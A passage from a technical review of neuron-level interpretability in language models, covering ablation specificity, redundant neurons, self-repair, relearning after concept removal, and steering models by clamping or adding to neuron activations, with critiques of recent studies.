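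The size of an effect is a poor measure of specificity, as a comparison with the language localizer shows. In Mistral-7B, ablating the 1% of coordinates chosen by contrasting sentences with non-word lists lowered the BLiMP score by 21.6 points. Ablating the 1% chosen for the phenomenon being tested lowered it by only 12.7 points. Ablating the localizer's coordinates did more damage to grammar, probably because it removed things the model needs for any sentence.

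Kryvosheieva and colleagues also found that different kinds of agreement share coordinates. On average, the groups for phenomena in different agreement categories, such as subject-verb and determiner-noun agreement, shared 15% to 23% of their coordinates, compared with 6% to 8% for agreement and other phenomena. But they didn't ablate one phenomenon's coordinates and test the model on another, so we don't know whether removing the coordinates for subject-verb agreement leaves the rest of the model's grammar intact.

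### Forty-six tasks in six models

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these tests, which did measure effects across tasks, using 46 of them in four domains: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. The test covered MLP neurons in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. Each task consisted of pairs of inputs with different correct answers, such as "86 + 15" and "86 + 16".

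Han and colleagues selected neurons by their estimated effect on the model's preference for the correct answer, calculated as activation difference times gradient. For each task, they kept the 0.1% of neurons with the highest positive scores, which came to between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons depending on the model.

They then set these neurons to their values from the alternative input while the model worked on a different task. For example, they could select neurons using two-number addition and test them on logic or buoyancy. They did not test neurons on the task used to select them, because the score already estimates the effect of this kind of swap, so an effect there would be trivial.

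Accuracy fell by 25.9 percentage points on average when the two tasks belonged to the same domain and by 2.5 points when they didn't.

| Domain of the ablated neurons | Loss on other tasks in the domain | Loss on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

The headline figure depends heavily on formal reasoning, which has 20 of the 46 tasks and therefore 380 of the 580 within-domain combinations. If each domain is weighted equally, the losses are 19.1 and 2.4 points, still a ratio of about eight. Some of the formal tasks are also very similar, such as adding or subtracting two numbers and doing the same with three. The evidence is weakest for social reasoning, where the result was not statistically significant in a permutation test (p = 0.074).

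The comparison group is an equal number of neurons that the same method picked for other domains. It is better in one respect than a group of random neurons, because these neurons are also important to the model. If the method had mainly found neurons that matter for everything, ablating them would have damaged performance in all the domains.

Swapping, however, leaves intact whatever a neuron contributes equally to both inputs. Language neurons might help the model read arithmetic questions without distinguishing "86 + 15" from "86 + 16", and the swap wouldn't reveal this. Han and colleagues therefore repeated the tests with mean and zero ablation in Qwen2.5-32B. The average losses over the four domains were:

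| Replacement | Same domain | Other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped input | 18.3 | 2.0 |
| Mean | 4.5 | 0.6 |
| Zero | 5.0 | 0.7 |

The damage within a domain was about four times smaller with mean or zero ablation than with the swap. As in the example with "are" and "is", the swap pushes the model towards the wrong answer, while the other methods only remove support for the right one. But the ratio between the columns stayed between seven and nine, so the specificity of the neurons doesn't depend on the swap. Any claim about how much the model relies on them has to be weaker, because Qwen still solved most of the problems without their normal activations.

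Specificity again fell as the group grew. In the same model, swapping the top 0.05% of neurons for each task did 13 times as much damage within the domain as outside it. Swapping the top 5% caused losses of 43.0 points within the domain and 16.6 outside it, a ratio of 2.6. The top-ranked neurons are thus the most specific, and adding more has a larger effect on the target but also does more damage to everything else.

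The similarity of tasks within a domain might explain part of the result. Seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template with two worked examples. Han and colleagues addressed this by comparing the overlap between tasks' neurons with the similarity of their prompts, and found that tasks in the same domain shared more neurons even after allowing for similarity in wording or meaning. In GPT-2, which fails the reasoning tasks, the same method separated language from reasoning but not the three kinds of reasoning from each other. Both checks concern which neurons the tasks share, so they don't show how much of the ablation damage comes from a shared template.

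They also tested free text by asking Qwen how a rubber band left in a hot car would differ from one kept at room temperature. Zeroing the top 5% of language neurons produced an answer with grammatical errors but correct physics, while zeroing the top 5% of physical-reasoning neurons produced a grammatical answer with incorrect physics. This is a single example with a much larger group of neurons than in the main tests, so it illustrates the result without adding much evidence.

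The study's results are encouraging for anyone looking for small groups of technical MLP neurons, but they don't show that activation differences are a reliable way to find them. A search by activation difference can also pick neurons that barely affect the output. The study's own method would be hard to apply to technical text because the two inputs in each pair need known answers and the same number of tokens.

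### Removing the neurons that every task shares

Selecting neurons by their estimated effect can also find neurons with a general role. Onami, Ma and colleagues (2026) found this in *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning*, a study of seven models and seven tasks. Three tasks were multiple-choice questions about Chinese, US and Swiss law. The others covered school mathematics, medicine, everyday physical knowledge and translation. They count units in both the attention blocks and the MLPs as neurons.

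Onami and colleagues also scored neurons by difference times gradient, with zero as the comparison value and the probability of the correct answer as the metric. They averaged the scores over training questions, selected the top 0.5% of neurons for each task, and set those neurons to zero on separate test questions. Accuracy on the task used to select the neurons usually fell to nearly zero.

Zeroing one task's neurons left the other tasks mostly unaffected in both Gemma models and GPT-OSS-20B, but in the two Qwen3 models it brought accuracy on nearly every task close to zero. The Qwen3 neurons were therefore far from specific, even though they would have passed a test that covered only the target task and a comparison with random neurons.

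The researchers then removed from each list the neurons that appeared in the top 0.5% for all seven tasks.

| Model | Neurons per task | Shared by all seven tasks | Percentage shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 5,529 | 316 | 6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 8,396 | 474 | 6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 9,338 | 1,310 | 14% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 4,945 | 359 | 7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1,305 | 0 | 0% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 5,488 | 1,078 | 20% |
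| Llama-3.1-8B | 5,570 | 2,055 | 37% |

After this step, zeroing a task's remaining neurons mainly damaged that task in every model. In Qwen3-8B, zeroing all 5,529 neurons damaged nearly every task, but leaving out just 316 of them largely confined the damage to one. The proportion of shared neurons doesn't reliably predict how much other tasks suffer. Gemma-3-12B had a larger proportion than the Qwen3 models, but its other tasks had hardly suffered even before the shared neurons were left out.

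A search for technical neurons could use this step too, by running the same selection for several unrelated concepts, such as French, sport and dialogue, and dropping any neuron that appears on every list. The result depends on which concepts are chosen for comparison. In the legal study, a neuron that mattered for six of the seven tasks stayed on the lists.

The effect also depended on group size. Zeroing the top 100 neurons or fewer had little effect, and most of the decline came as the group grew from 100 to 1,000 neurons. Zeroing the top 1% instead of the top 0.5% brought performance on nearly all tasks close to zero. Only groups within a limited size range affected their own task while sparing the others.

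The neurons for the three legal tasks overlapped more than most, and in the Gemma models and GPT-OSS-20B, zeroing the neurons for one legal task tended to lower scores on the other two. Onami and colleagues take this as a sign that some legal neurons are used for several countries' laws, but they describe the tendency as weak. In four models, the legal neurons also overlapped substantially with those for medicine and physical knowledge.

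The scores are uncertain evidence of what all these neurons do. The physical-knowledge task has two possible answers, so guessing should score about 50%. Several models scored 0% after ablation, and the intact Gemma-4-E4B scored only 0.8%. Scores this far below chance suggest that the models often failed to answer in the required form. Zeroing random neurons also raised Llama's score on the Chinese legal questions from 25% to 46% and lowered its score on the Swiss ones from 35% to 10%, which is hard to explain by changes in legal knowledge.

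Some of the "task-specific" neurons may therefore help a model answer questions in a particular format. This would also fit the overlap between law, medicine and physical knowledge, since all of these tasks are multiple choice. One could check this by comparing the probabilities the model gives to the possible answers, which doesn't require it to write a valid reply. If the ablated model still gives the right answer the highest probability, it has kept the knowledge but lost the ability to reply in the expected format.

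## Why removing single neurons can mislead

Removing neurons one at a time can mislead, even though it seems more precise than removing thousands at once. The test can make a neuron that the model relies on look useless, or one unrelated to the concept look essential.

### Two neurons with the same signal

Suppose two invented neurons, H and J, both have an activation of 1 on technical text and 0 on other text. A later layer adds their activations but treats any total above 1 as 1. The model's preference for a technical term over a plain one is then

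preference = 4 × min(1, H + J)

| Neurons ablated | H + J | Preference | Loss of preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| H | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| J | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| H and J | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Either H or J alone is enough to produce the preference, so ablating only one has no effect. The two individual effects sum to 0, although the pair accounts for the whole preference. Ablating a neuron that the model never uses would also have no effect.

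Gradients have the same problem. When both neurons are at 1, a small change in either leaves the preference at 4, so multiplying each neuron's difference by its gradient gives 0. Integrated gradients also gives 0 if only one neuron moves while the other stays at 1. If both move together from 0 to 1, each has an average gradient of 2, and their scores add up to 4.

Testing every pair would find H and J, but Llama 3.1 8B has about 105 billion pairs of MLP neurons. A more practical approach is to choose a promising group first and then ablate different parts of it. Shilov and colleagues did this with the six neurons that, after "an", promote words beginning with a vowel. They set nearly all the other MLP neurons in those layers to zero, then tested all 64 subsets of the six. The table shows how much the predictions differed from the intact model's, averaged over 100 prompts on which the full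 group had passed their tests.

| Group members removed | Mean Kullback–Leibler divergence |
|---|---|
| None | 0.06 |
| Any one | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| Those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| Those in layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
| All six | 4.56 |

The neuron in layer 14 is the strongest, giving a divergence of 0.68 when it is the only one kept. But removing it from the full group does almost no damage, because the others can replace it. Even the neurons in layers 5 and 12 are enough to keep the divergence at about 0.2. Removing one neuron at a time would therefore make the strongest neuron look as unimportant as the weakest.

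Other groups have less redundancy. In a group of seven neurons that copies a name from earlier in the text, removing one neuron in layer 23 raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. The increase might be smaller in an intact model, where other neurons in the same layers could compensate.

### Damage unrelated to the concept

Removing neurons can mislead in two ways. General damage to the model can be mistaken for evidence about the concept, and a concept's survival can be mistaken for evidence that the removed neurons played no part in it. *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning* (2026) has examples of both in the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5. Switching off 23 neurons selected for "Van Gogh" removed the painter's style but also made unrelated pictures worse, possibly because the neurons served several concepts. With 14 neurons selected for "Dog" switched off,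 the model could still draw dogs, either because other neurons took over or because the search had picked the wrong ones.

Removing a large part of a model can do so much damage that it hardly matters which neurons are removed. In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) removed half the neurons of DistilGPT2, a small language model they had trained to recognise names. Removing the half most closely associated with place names lowered the F1 score from 0.434 to 0.385, while removing a random half lowered it from 0.443 to 0.219.

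A model may also need a single component for much more than the concept being studied. In *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, Mishra (2026) ablated three random attention heads from early layers of a seven-billion-parameter reasoning model, one at a time. Two of them changed its accuracy on maths problems by less than 2 points, but the third lowered it by 45 points. Mishra draws no conclusion from this preliminary test, but it illustrates why an ablation should be compared with many random ones.

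Mishra also tried to separate reasoning from general importance by subtracting each neuron's importance on other text. Ablating the top 1% of neurons by this corrected score raised the loss on reasoning by 0.42, compared with 0.70 for the top 1% by plain importance. Mishra concludes that importance for reasoning can't be separated from general importance. However, leaving generally important neurons off the list should reduce the damage to reasoning in any case. The neurons on the corrected list could still be specific to reasoning if the damage to other text fell even more, which a test across domains like Han and colleagues' could show.

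### Do single-neuron scores repeat on new data?

If a neuron's importance is a stable property, its importance score should be similar on different samples of text. Mishra tested this on models' own correct solutions to school maths problems from the GSM8K dataset. A neuron counted as important if removing it raised the model's loss on the solution's tokens.

Split-half agreement measures how well such scores repeat. The researcher divides the solutions into two halves, ranks the neurons separately on each half, and calculates the rank correlation:

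agreement = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n(n² − 1))

For example, if four neurons rank 1, 2, 3, 4 on one half and 2, 1, 4, 3 on the other, each rank differs by 1 and the agreement is 1 − 24/60 = 0.6. Identical rankings give 1, and unrelated ones give about 0. Mishra repeated the test with groups of neurons:

| Neurons removed together | Split-half agreement |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 |
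| 3 | −0.37 |
| 30 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 0.78 |

The ranking of single neurons on one half therefore barely predicted the ranking on the other. The negative correlation for groups of three suggests that the correlations vary considerably by chance.

Mishra doesn't explain how the neurons were grouped. If the groups were random, the result shows how many neurons one has to remove to get a measurable effect, but not that the model reasons with units of about 100 neurons.

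The single-neuron effects were also too small to measure reliably. The median was 0.000024, while rounding alone could change the loss by about 0.0001. If neurons have independent effects and the noise, for groups of any size, is four times as large as a typical single-neuron effect, the expected agreement for groups of G neurons is G/(G + 16). This gives 0.06 for single neurons, 0.65 for groups of 30 and 0.86 for groups of 100. The actual agreement rose more slowly, but noise alone could explain why it was so low for single neurons.

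Mishra offers a different explanation, that the effects of single neurons cancel out. In 45 of 50 groups of 100 neurons, removing the whole group raised the loss. But when the neurons were removed one at a time, the changes in loss added up to a negative number in all 50 groups, as if removing a neuron usually helped.

A small measurement error could produce the same pattern. If every single-neuron measurement is too low by 0.00002, the sum over 100 neurons is too low by 0.002. The group effects were typically about a tenth of the size of these sums, so such an error could easily reverse the sign. Mishra also reports that gradient estimates for single neurons had a rank correlation of 0.65 with the true ablation effects, too low to pass the study's own check.

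The neuron results cover one model family and one kind of task. They also use the loss averaged over every token of a solution, which can hide a neuron that matters on only a few tokens. For example, a neuron that lowers the loss by 1 on one token in 10,000 has an average effect of 0.0001, about the size of the rounding error. A test on technical text could miss a neuron for a rare term in the same way.

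Mishra's finding doesn't extend to all tasks, because single neurons can have large effects on others. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) asked models whether statements were true or false. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, they replaced one layer-18 neuron's activation with its activation on a matching statement that had the opposite answer. This reduced the model's preference for the correct answer by 53%. Swapping activations does more damage than removing the signal would, but the effect is still far above the noise.

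### Small groups that pass stricter tests

Shilov and colleagues tested much smaller groups. A group explained a layer's contribution to a prediction only if it passed three tests, in which they set neurons to zero at the last token of a prompt:

- Necessity: removing the group changes the prediction substantially, with a divergence of at least 0.7.
- Layer necessity: removing nearly all the MLP neurons in the same layers also gives a divergence of at least 0.7.
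- Sufficiency: keeping the group and removing nearly all the other MLP neurons in those layers gives a divergence of at most 0.2.

The last two tests kept the few neurons that matter on many prompts. Testing layer necessity rules out cases where the group of neurons seems sufficient only because the model doesn't need those layers.

Groups that passed include seven neurons that copy names, eight that add numbers, and nine that choose between "is" and "are" after "there". Other examples range from 2 to 42 neurons. The real groups explained 10.3% of new prompts. Groups made by shuffling neurons between them still explained about 3% of prompts, so not all of the 10.3% is evidence that the real groups are meaningful. But the real groups did about as well on new prompts as on the prompts used to find them, where they explained 10.2%.

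This need not conflict with Mishra's advice to use groups of at least 100, because the two studies measure different things. Mishra asked whether a ranking repeats when the effects are averaged over whole maths solutions. Shilov and colleagues asked whether neurons that are often important together can account for one prediction. They tested a group only on prompts where at least one member already had a high attribution score. A group can determine the word after "an" and still have almost no effect on the average loss of a maths solution.

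The studies agree that testing neurons one at a time can underrate a useful neuron, as with the "an" group. Mishra's advice conflicts with the other results only if it is taken as a general rule, since small groups and even single neurons can have clear effects on suitable prompts.

For technical writing, the choice of score may matter more than group size. In a smaller experiment, Shilov and colleagues grouped neurons with large activations, ignoring gradients. These groups explained 2.7% of prompts, slightly less than shuffled groups (2.9%), while groups chosen by activation times gradient explained 9.9%. The test used the size of activations rather than the difference in activation between two sets of passages, so scoring neurons by that difference might work better.

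Some groups promote the vocabulary of a subject, such as football or abstract algebra. A language model labeled 9% of the groups as this kind, but they accounted for only 3% of the explained prompts, compared with 31% for groups for common phrases. A group for technical writing in general may therefore be harder to find than one for a particular phrase.

### Removing a direction instead of a unit

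If many neurons add the same signal to the residual stream, one can remove it from all of them at once by removing a direction. For a layer output v and a direction d of length 1, the new output is

v − (v·d)d

Suppose two units add (1, 0.2) and (1, −0.3), for a total of (2, −0.1), and the direction d is (1, 0). Ablating the first unit leaves (1, −0.3), which still contains half the signal along d. Removing the component along d from the total leaves (0, −0.1).

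*Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (Oskin, 2026) compared the two methods in an unusual 125-million-parameter model. Part of each MLP consists of units that combine two values between 0 and 1, A and B. One type of unit computes A × B ("A and B") and the other A × (1 − B) ("A and not B"). This makes some units readable. For example, one pair in the first layer separates punctuation and words like "the" from content words like "Nintendo".

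Ablating this unit's contribution changed the loss by less than 0.001. But removing the direction that separates the two kinds of words raised the loss 148 times as much as removing a random direction. For a direction that marks sentence boundaries, the ratio was 228. Oskin concludes that the model uses the features but spreads each one over many units.

Removing a random direction can be as weak a comparison as removing a group of inactive neurons, since the direction may contain very little of the layer's signal. Removing the direction between the two kinds of words did only 1.6 times as much damage on words like "the" as elsewhere, so the damage wasn't confined to those words. The ratios show that the direction matters, but not how specific it is.

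The design may have affected the result too, because these units can't take large positive and negative values as standard gated neurons can. Removing all the special units raised the loss by 5.16, while removing an equal number of random ordinary units raised it by 4.63. Oskin attributes much of this damage to units coming to depend on one another during training.

### Self-repair within one forward pass

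When part of a model is removed, later parts sometimes make up for some of the loss, an effect researchers call self-repair. It happens while the model processes a single input, without any change to its weights. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found it when they ablated whole attention layers (*The Hydra Effect*, 2023). It occurred even in models trained without dropout, so training with missing units can't be the only cause.

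Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the work to single attention heads on ordinary text. They first measured a head's direct effect on the logit of the correct next token. They then ablated the head and calculated

self-repair = change in logit − change in direct effect

If an attention head has a direct effect of 0.5 on a logit but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up for the other 0.3. This is called self-repair. Rushing and Nanda found it in later layers of several model families. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly between tokens, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

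Part of the effect, possibly 30%, came from normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a measure of its size before the model calculates the logits. If removing the head makes the stream 2% smaller, normalisation scales up what is left by about 2%. With an original logit of 10 and a direct effect of 0.5, the new logit is 9.5 × 1.02 = 9.69, so it falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. Small sets of MLP neurons also contributed, because they normally cancel some of the head's output and cancel less when the head is gone.

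Ahmad and colleagues argue that neurons that appear to compensate for a removed neuron are following the same rule as before. They call these neurons counterweights. Suppose neuron P adds 4 to the preference for the correct answer, and neuron Q takes P's output as input and subtracts 1. Removing P also stops Q from subtracting, so the preference falls by 3 instead of 4, even though Q's rule hasn't changed.

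To test this, they changed the activation of the main neurons in small steps, from its normal value to its value on a statement with the opposite answer. The response of later units should jump suddenly if they switch on only after serious damage, but follow a straight line if they are counterweights. Of 81 later units, including MLP neurons and parts of attention heads, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted to the responses at three activation levels predicted the responses at two levels in between, with a median error of 9% of each unit's range.

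This is good evidence for counterweights in the true-or-false task. It doesn't show how common they are, because the researchers chose units whose output vectors promote or suppress words about truth. The straight-line rule also stopped holding when they pushed the activation far beyond its natural range.

Zero ablation, which sets a neuron's activation to zero, can bias the model towards one answer. For example, if a neuron's activation is 5 on a true statement and 4 on the matching false one, setting it to zero pushes the model strongly towards "false" on both. The test then partly measures this bias.

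Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) developed a way to find the parts of a model that take over when others are removed, described in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. They used sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", which GPT-2 completes with "Mary". Three attention heads help produce the right name, but removing them reduces its advantage of 2.57 over the wrong name by only 0.28. Earlier work had identified eight backup heads.

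The method ablates each candidate twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the three main heads, and ranks candidates by how much their effect grows. In the example with H and J, ablating J has no effect at first but causes a drop of 4 once H is removed. Ablating an unused neuron has no effect either time.

This ranking separated the backup heads from the others with an AUROC of 0.94, compared with at most 0.67 for scores from the intact model. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage gave an AUROC of only 0.40, so the result depends on which heads are missing. Gong and colleagues tested only attention heads, and ablating every MLP neuron twice would be slow. But a version based on gradients also reached 0.94, so a similar search for backup neurons may be practical.

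### Relearning after removal

Relearning differs from self-repair because it requires further training, which changes the weights. In 2024, Lo and colleagues took DistilBERT, a small version of BERT, trained to recognise names, and removed the half of its neurons most closely associated with place names. The neurons' numbering suggests that they are hidden-state coordinates. The F1 score fell from 0.937 to 0.034, but recovered to 0.915 after two more passes through the training data.

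Before the removal, the neurons most closely associated with place names were concentrated in the last layer. After retraining, they were most common in layer 4 of 6. One neuron that had responded to words such as "Bronze" and "Egyptian" now also responded to "Damascus" and "Maltese". Removing a concept's neurons therefore doesn't stop a model from later representing the concept elsewhere. However, the retraining used labelled names, so the model may have learned the task again instead of recovering hidden knowledge. DistilGPT2 finished with a higher F1 score than before the removal (0.507 compared with 0.434), so some of its improvement was new learning.

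Later studies have tried to separate the two explanations. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) describes a test in which a model trains on paragraphs about an erased concept. The paragraphs don't contain the answers to the test questions, so if the model can answer the questions afterwards, it had probably kept the information. With two erasure methods in Gemma-2-2B, recovery levelled off after two passes through the paragraphs.

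In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026), researchers erased a logical clause from a network and then trained it on other clauses. The erased clause could return, and the changes in the weights largely reversed the erasure. This is stronger evidence of hidden knowledge because the new data didn't contain the erased clause.

Image models can also recover an erased style quickly. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) tested six ways to remove Van Gogh's style, including one that prunes neurons. After 100 steps of further training on pictures in that style, the pruned model and most of the others produced it again in the great majority of images. However, they may have learned the style anew from those pictures. To show that they had kept some knowledge of it, one would have to test whether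 they learn it faster than a model that had never seen it.

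## Setting neurons to chosen values, and acting on part of their range

Removing neurons tests whether a model still works without them. A researcher can also raise the activations of technical neurons while the model writes about something else, such as a birthday party. If the text turns technical, those neurons can induce the concept. Radford and colleagues did this with sentiment by holding their sentiment unit at +1 or −1.

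### Clamping, scaling and adding

Clamping replaces a neuron's activation with a fixed value, such as its mean or its 99th percentile on the positive examples. Scaling multiplies the activation by a factor, and adding raises it by a constant. Suppose a neuron averages 2 on technical text, with a 99th percentile of 7, and has activations of −0.1, 0.5 and 3 on three tokens of a plain passage:

| Operation | New activations |
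|---|---|
| None | −0.1, 0.5, 3 |
| Clamp to the mean | 2, 2, 2 |
| Clamp to the 99th percentile | 7, 7, 7 |
| Scale by 3 | −0.3, 1.5, 9 |
| Add the mean | 1.9, 2.5, 5 |

Clamping a neuron removes all variation in its activation between tokens. A neuron that normally responds to a few specialist terms then contributes as much at every comma as it does at those terms. Clamping to a high quantile makes this worse, because each neuron reaches its 99th percentile now and then, but hundreds of neurons probably never all reach theirs on every token of real text.

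Scaling a neuron's activation keeps its pattern across tokens but has almost no effect if the neuron is inactive, so it can strengthen a concept already in the text but is unlikely to introduce a new one. Adding a constant to the activation works on inactive neurons and preserves the differences between tokens, but it can push active neurons beyond their usual range.

The choice of quantile also depends on the sign of the neuron's response. If a neuron marks technical text with negative activations, a high quantile is at the wrong end of its range, so the researcher needs a low one. The mean and the median work for neurons of either sign.

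### What a successful induction leaves open

Inducing a concept by setting neurons to chosen values doesn't show that the model normally uses those neurons for it. Suppose each unit of a neuron's activation raises the model's preference for a technical term over a plain one by 0.5, and the neuron's activation is only 0.1 higher on technical text than on plain text. The neuron then normally adds only 0.05 more to that preference on technical text. Clamping it to 20 adds about 10, and the text fills with technical terms. The experiment shows the effect of the neuron's output vector at 200 times the natural difference in activation.

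It helps to try several values, starting within each neuron's natural range, and to shift random neurons from the same layers by the same amount as a control. Ablating these concept neurons on technical text can then show whether the model depends on their normal activations.

Steering can also reveal neurons that single ablations miss. In the example with neurons H and J, removing only one of them had no effect. But on a plain passage, where both are 0, setting H to 1 raises the preference for a technical term from 0 to 4.

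### Expert units and the first language neurons

In 2022, Suau and colleagues set the activations of their expert units to fixed values to control what transformer language models write. *On the Multilingual Ability of Decoder-based Pre-trained Language Models* (Kojima, Okimura and colleagues, 2024) describes the method as looking for units that respond to word-level concepts, such as one meaning of an ambiguous word. The method scored each unit using its maximum activation over each passage.

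Kojima and colleagues adapted the method to languages. They collected 500 texts in each of six languages and averaged each neuron's activation over a text's tokens. For each language, they took the 1,000 neurons with the highest average precision and the 1,000 with the lowest, because low activation can also indicate a language. While the model generated text, they fixed each of these 2,000 neurons at its median activation on texts in the target language.

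They define neurons broadly, counting 1,359,872 in the seven-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. That is about four times its number of MLP neurons, so the total must include units from other parts of each layer.

They had each model write 100 texts from an empty prompt and used a classifier to identify the language of each text. The table gives the share in the target language, averaged over the six languages.

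| Model | No intervention | Highest 1,000 | Lowest 1,000 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGLM, 564 million parameters | 9.3% | 80.3% | 38.5% | 88.3% |
| BLOOM, 1.7 billion | 12.3% | 55.0% | 59.5% | 92.7% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 14.5% | 15.3% | 20.5% | 35.7% |

Clamping the neurons with the lowest scores sometimes changed the output more than clamping those with the highest. For Chinese in BLOOM, clamping the lowest 1,000 produced Chinese in 89% of texts, compared with 1% for the highest 1,000, so a search for high activations alone would have missed the neurons that were more effective for steering.

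A text can be in the right language and still be poor. One of XGLM's Spanish texts was little more than a list of South American countries that repeated Paraguay and Colombia several times. As Kojima and colleagues clamped more neurons, the share of texts in the target language rose at first, usually until they had clamped between 1,000 and 10,000. Beyond that, text quality fell and the sentences eventually broke down.

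They then asked the models to translate English sentences "into a target language" without naming one. Clamping Llama 2's German neurons raised the share of German outputs from 0% to 66%. The BLEU score, a 0-to-100 measure of how closely a translation matches a reference, rose from 2.6 to 17.7. The smaller XGLM produced German 38% of the time, but its BLEU score was 0, and it tended to write the word "Deutsch" instead of a translation.

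Clamping the neurons could determine the output language when the prompt left it open, but seldom overrode a prompt that named one. When the prompt specified German, clamping the Spanish, French, Chinese or Japanese neurons changed the language in at most 3% of cases. In one exception, the prompt specified Japanese and clamping the Chinese neurons produced Chinese 96% of the time.

Even clamping the right neurons lowered the quality of the output. Llama 2 already wrote German 96% of the time when asked to. Clamping its German neurons at their median raised this to 99% but lowered the BLEU score from 32.8 to 24.4. This may be because clamping removes whatever information the neurons' token-by-token variation carries.

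### Adding to language neurons

In *Language Arithmetics* (2025), Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues tried adding to neurons' activations instead of clamping them. They studied 21 languages in newer models and chose neurons by LAPE. Most of the language neurons in Llama-3.1-8B were in layers 17 to 28 of 32, whereas Kojima and colleagues had found them in the first and last few layers of older models. The two studies selected neurons differently, so the change of models may not fully explain why the locations differ.

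For the main test, they asked six simple questions, such as "What is your name?", in each language and tried to make the model answer in another. They added each target-language neuron's average activation on that language to its current activation. In a second version, they also switched off the neurons for the question's language, by setting them to zero or a small negative value. With the 5% of neurons that LAPE ranked as most selective, the success rates in Llama-3.1-8B were:

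| Operation on target-language neurons | On its own | With the question's language switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Adding | 43.3% | 55.4% |
| Clamping | 32.8% | 42.8% |

Gurgurov and colleagues suggest that adding works better because it disturbs the model's internal state less. Adding may also work better because it raises the neurons' activations more. If the model starts to answer in German, its German neurons become active anyway. For a neuron that averages 2 on German, adding that average then brings it to about 4, while clamping keeps it at 2. Also testing clamping at 4 would help separate the two explanations.

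The rates count any answer in the target language, good or bad, and Gurgurov and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't examine the answers' fluency closely. Forcing a language may also change what the answer says. When the researchers forced German and asked the model in Russian where it was from, it said it came from Germany.

They also added to the activations of language neurons while the models translated, answered questions about a text, or judged whether one sentence follows from another. Strengthening the language of the task usually improved performance. But strengthening almost any language improved performance in Hindi and Urdu, and strengthening Chinese or Tibetan neurons improved it in some Romance and Germanic languages. The researchers suggest that polysemantic neurons and overlaps between the groups of language neurons explain this. These gains aren't specific to one language,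 and adding to random neurons would show whether the gains depend on language neurons at all.

Switching off the neurons for one language after another changed which language Llama answered in. With its English neurons off, it answered some of 70 English questions in Spanish, French or Russian. When the French neurons were switched off too, its answers shifted mainly to Russian. Some answers were still in English after every step, so these neurons don't hold everything the model needs to write English.

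### Amplifying a language and its side effects

In *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons*, Rahmanisa, Andrylie and colleagues (2025) studied how large the new value should be, comparing fixed values with values taken from the sentence the model was processing. For the fixed values, they averaged each neuron's activation over each sentence in the target language and used the highest or the median of these averages. For the sentence-based values, they found the neuron's highest activation in the current sentence, then either clamped the neuron to that value or added the value to its activation.

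They scored each setting by how often it moved the model's preference towards the answer in the target language. Both fixed values succeeded more than 90% of the time on average, significantly more often than the values from the current sentence. For example, clamping Tamil neurons in a small Qwen model to the fixed maximum moved its preference from Indonesian towards Tamil on every prompt, while clamping them to the current sentence's maximum did so on only 1%. This is expected, since Tamil neurons are mostly inactive on an Indonesian sentence, so even their maximum there is low.

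The score counts any change, however small. If the intervention lowers the Indonesian answer from 1,000 times as likely as the Tamil one to 900 times as likely, that counts as a success, even though the model would still answer in Indonesian.

Setting English neurons to zero, which should weaken English, also moved the models from Indonesian towards English on 84% to 100% of prompts. This is probably because the activation function gives slightly negative values for many inputs, so zero may be a small increase for these neurons on Indonesian text. Clamping them to the current sentence's 10th percentile moved the models towards English on only 5% to 34% of prompts.

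Rahmanisa and colleagues then measured side effects in six models by clamping neurons to the fixed maximum during three kinds of test. The table gives the lowest and highest average change in accuracy among the six models, in percentage points.

| Test | Amplifying the test's own language | Amplifying another language |
|---|---|---|
| Include-lite (knowledge) | +0.2 to +1.0 | −1.0 to +0.5 |
| XWinograd (common sense) | −0.8 to +1.3 | −7.2 to −3.4 |
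| XCOPA (common sense) | −0.4 to +0.1 | −6.0 to −1.4 |

Amplifying the right language therefore made little difference on average, although some languages gained up to 10%, and amplifying the wrong one usually did harm. For technical neurons, the equivalent test would be to ask the same factual questions with and without the intervention, because the model could write in a more technical style while getting more facts wrong.

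### Sixty questionnaire items about personality

*Psychological Concept Neurons*, from April 2026, tested concepts that are more abstract than a language and harder to recognise in the output: the Big Five personality traits of extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, negative emotionality and open-mindedness. It used the 60 statements of a standard questionnaire, each labelled with one trait. The model had to name the trait a statement was about, so the study tested how models recognise traits in text, not whether they show those traits themselves.

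Most of the analysis used Llama-3-8B-Instruct. For each trait, the researchers took the 30% of MLP units with the highest average precision. To turn one trait into another, they clamped the new trait's units to the 99th percentile of their values on statements about that trait. They also clamped the original trait's units to the 1st percentile of their values on statements about other traits.

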